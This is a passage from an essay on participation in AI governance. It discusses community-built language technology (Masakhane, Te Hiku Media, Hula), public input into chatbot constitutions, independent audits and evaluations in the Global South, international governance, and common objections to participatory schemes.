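None of these three studies measured how much participants changed a system. Measuring that would require a record of what participants asked for and what the developers did about it. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger for this purpose, and defines participation as influence that people can document and link to a change in the system or its governance. Such a ledger would make it harder for a bank to claim that it had listened. However, the definition includes labelling data, so it would count Faith as a participant.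 Her labels change models, but she has no say over what the models are for. For similar reasons, Birhane and colleagues warn against confusing participation with labour.

### Three communities that built their own technology

Masakhane is an online network of people who build software for African languages, which large companies had mostly neglected. More than 400 people from over 20 countries took part in its early work on machine translation. Birhane and colleagues report that anyone could join and move between roles, such as translating sentences and building models. Meeting agendas were public, and members voted on them. The members collected, annotated and evaluated the data themselves, and produced 46 benchmarks for translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English.

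Masakhane's members controlled the work but had less control over what happened to it afterwards. The network shares data openly, and Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could use it to build profitable products without helping the speakers or the network.

Members did the work largely in their own time, and later projects also needed expensive computing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes Uhura, a Masakhane benchmark that tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI. Another, AfroBench, covered 64 African languages with credits from two providers. If a provider doesn't renew its credits, the researchers may be unable to test that provider's next model.

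Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that licenses its data under *kaitiakitanga*, is a charity that belongs to and serves Māori, according to *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022). In 2018 Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days, enough to build speech recognition and other language tools. Te Hiku then had to stop companies from obtaining the recordings, because it believed that sharing them would let firms with no connection to te reo Māori shape the language's future. It insisted that Māori should build any technology that used the recordings and be the main beneficiaries.

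This is full control, because it includes the power to refuse. It also costs money. In 2019 the New Zealand government granted Te Hiku about NZ$13 million over seven years for its language platform, a sum few communities could raise by themselves. A licence also binds only those who get the data from Te Hiku, so a company can still train a worse model on Māori speech it finds elsewhere on the internet.

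*Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform for Hula, a language with about 10,000 speakers in Papua New Guinea. Community members started and designed the platform, and they govern its data. Volunteers translate English sentences and record speech, and elders lead the review of the results. The platform is meant to support translation and speech recognition later.

In all three cases, people gained power over technology for their own language. This gave them little power over the conditions that had weakened some of these languages, such as the dominance of English in New Zealand or the movement of Hula speakers to towns where people speak Tok Pisin.

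### Public input into a chatbot's principles

No single community can own a general-purpose chatbot in this way, because it affects almost everyone. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project instead asked the public for principles, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude partly with a "constitution", a written list of such principles. About 1,000 Americans, broadly representative in age, gender, income and region, submitted 1,127 proposed rules online and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals.

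Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a public constitution, about half of which overlapped with the company's own. It then trained two similar models, one on each constitution. They performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions, including disability. The comparison between the two models makes this unusually good evidence that participants changed a system.

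The participants had some influence but much less power. Anthropic chose the question, screened the statements, wrote the final principles and decided what to do with the result. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of Claude 3, though it was free to take none. OpenAI also held a consultation in 2025, asking more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge chatbot answers. It compared their views with the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, and adopted some of the changes this suggested.

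*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale, the Democracy Levels, for judging such exercises. Tech Policy Press explains that at the lower levels, where it places a few early company experiments, the public only informs a company's decision. At higher levels the result binds the company, and further up the public process governs itself, which nobody has yet achieved on a large scale. Anthropic could move up the scale by promising in advance to adopt every principle that wins, say, 80% support, unless an independent panel agreed that it was dangerous.

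Even a binding vote would decide only the questions put to voters. *Co-Producing AI* (2025), which counts Collective Constitutional AI among participatory projects, observes that most such projects leave experts to define the problem and make decisions about deployment. For example, Americans who vote on how politely a chatbot should disagree have no say in what its data labellers earn, and the labellers have no vote on either question.

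### Who can examine a system?

Being informed transfers no power by itself, but people can't object to faults they never hear about. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, found fewer than 20 published, independent audits and assessments from the past decade of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector of Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard wrote for Eticas, an organisation that carries out such audits, so they have an interest in the demand for them. Their total also depends on what they could find and what they counted, but a few missed audits would hardly close the gap.

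Eticas examined a child-welfare model that a Latin American government uses to score 3.9 million children every month. The model is meant to find children whose rights are at risk, but it predicts whether the state will place a child in a protection programme away from the family, so it tends to miss children whom the authorities have never noticed. Eticas tested five possible targets and found that the developers had chosen placement because the model could predict it best.

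The system also looks more accurate than it is. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranks children by risk. But when it flags the 5% of children with the highest scores, it identifies 73% of those whom the state later separates from their families, a group of about three in every 1,000 children. If these rates held for all 3.9 million children, the system would flag about 195,000, including about 8,500 of the 11,700 who were later separated, and miss about 3,200.

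Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it have never released it. The model had 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. Parents could have challenged that imbalance without any training in statistics, but they never had the chance.

Outsiders sometimes gain access to government systems through the courts. In Buenos Aires, civil-society groups brought a constitutional challenge to a facial recognition system that the city was allowed to use only to find fugitives. Court-ordered examinations found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. In the Indian state of Telangana, by contrast, Amnesty International tried to audit a government system but could not get access.

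Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the main obstacle is that nobody requires or pays for audits. They carried out 13 light assessments in Africa, Asia and the Pacific on modest budgets, and every system had problems that developers could fix. They want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of funding, and to guarantee in the contract that the evaluations will be published. This would probably work faster than waiting for new laws. It would also give more power to funders, many of them in rich countries, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that the regions where the systems operate should have their own auditors.

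Having local auditors is not enough if they depend on somebody else's equipment. Adan and colleagues separate the authority to design an evaluation from control over what it runs on, such as computing, funding and access to models. They searched more than 200 sources for African evaluation projects from late 2022 to 2025 and found 12 that met their criteria. Three researchers coded each one independently and then settled their disagreements. Five of the projects illustrate the range:

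| Evaluation | Who designed it | Who controlled the resources | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| International multilingual safety test | Outside institutions | Outside institutions | None |
| International test of AI agents | Kenya, in part | Outside institutions | Minimal |
| Uhura benchmark | African researchers | Outside institutions | Partial |
| InkubaLM language model | African researchers | African researchers, in part | Partial |
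| Sunbird speech recognition | African researchers | African researchers | High |

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that part of this pattern follows from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Money is not the only obstacle. One study of pregnancy scans from hospitals in five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card. African clinicians collected the images, but none of them designed the study or did the analysis.

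A network of government AI safety institutes carried out the international tests in the table, and Kenya's institute is its only African member. In the multilingual test, Kenya's staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the later test, they wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing that included local risks. No document records that Kenya ran any of the models. Canada didn't run any either, so poverty can't fully explain the division of work, and either country may have chosen its role. But automatic scoring in the later test was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Other countries controlled the scoring, although Kenya's experts were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili.

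### A place in international governance

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reviews treaties, declarations and national strategies. It uses "Global Majority" to mean marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. Five of them, all in Latin America, helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international agreement on AI. None of the five had signed it by July 2025. Four Global Majority countries belong to the OECD, and several others follow its AI principles without being members.

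To find out who shaped an agreement, a researcher could compare successive drafts and check which countries' proposals survived. Counting negotiators and signatures can't establish this. Okolo and Raji do not compare drafts, but they call on governments to have Global Majority countries help originate agreements instead of signing finished ones.

By Png's test, African governments set their own agenda at a summit in Rwanda in April 2025. The summit produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed, and a proposal for a $60 billion fund for infrastructure and new companies. Whether these governments also control the resources depends on who pays into the fund and on what terms.

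Civil-society groups are in a weaker position than governments. TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* reports that a series of meetings with more than 500 participants concluded that these groups' role in the international AI summits had been largely symbolic. Invitations alone don't help groups that can't afford to travel. In March 2026 the African digital rights group Paradigm Initiative asked for money as well as invitations, according to CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for Global South role in AI governance dialogue* (2026).

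### Four objections

The people with the most to gain from participating often have the least time for it. If 12 tenants meet the bank for three hours a month, together they give up 432 hours a year. They also have to learn how the model works before they can argue about it, which Birhane and colleagues call an epistemic burden. The bank's managers do all this on salary. The bank could pay the tenants too, but they may then hesitate to criticise it. A regulator could avoid this problem by charging every bank a small fee and giving the money to borrowers' associations.

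The people who take part may not represent the rest of their community. Birhane and colleagues note that invitations usually miss the worst-off, including people who can't read well or don't belong to the right networks. Selecting people from many countries doesn't solve the problem. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI with 40 members from 40 countries, but an opinion article, Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, observes that most of them studied in North America or Europe and built their careers in richer countries. A random sample, like the one Anthropic tried to approximate, represents a population better. But its members go home afterwards, and nobody can hold them to account or rely on them to check that the company kept its promises. A tenants' association can be held to account and can keep checking, although it may neglect tenants who never joined. For the lending case,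 an elected association that also surveys other borrowers seems the best compromise.

Members of a community also disagree with each other. Hula elders might reject recordings in which young people mix in Tok Pisin, although many young people talk that way. If the elders make the final decision, the technology will serve some speakers better than others. A community can reduce this danger, but not remove it, by letting members vote, recording the views of those who lose, and allowing individuals to withdraw their own data. A company that decided for everyone would face the same disagreements and know less about them.

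The last objection is that companies consult people for show. The bank might invite six tenants to a panel, ignore their advice, and tell the regulator that it had worked closely with the community. Mushkani would not consider this claim adequately documented unless the bank recorded who took part, at what stage, which decisions they could influence and how their views affected the result. Organised borrowers are also harder to ignore, as Young's idea of collective ability implies.

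Even an honest panel has limited authority. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation run by private companies can't replace democratic government, especially where officials use force. A dozen residents chosen by a software company can't consent to police surveillance on behalf of their city. The regulator in the lending case should listen to the tenants on the panel about their debts, and then investigate for itself.
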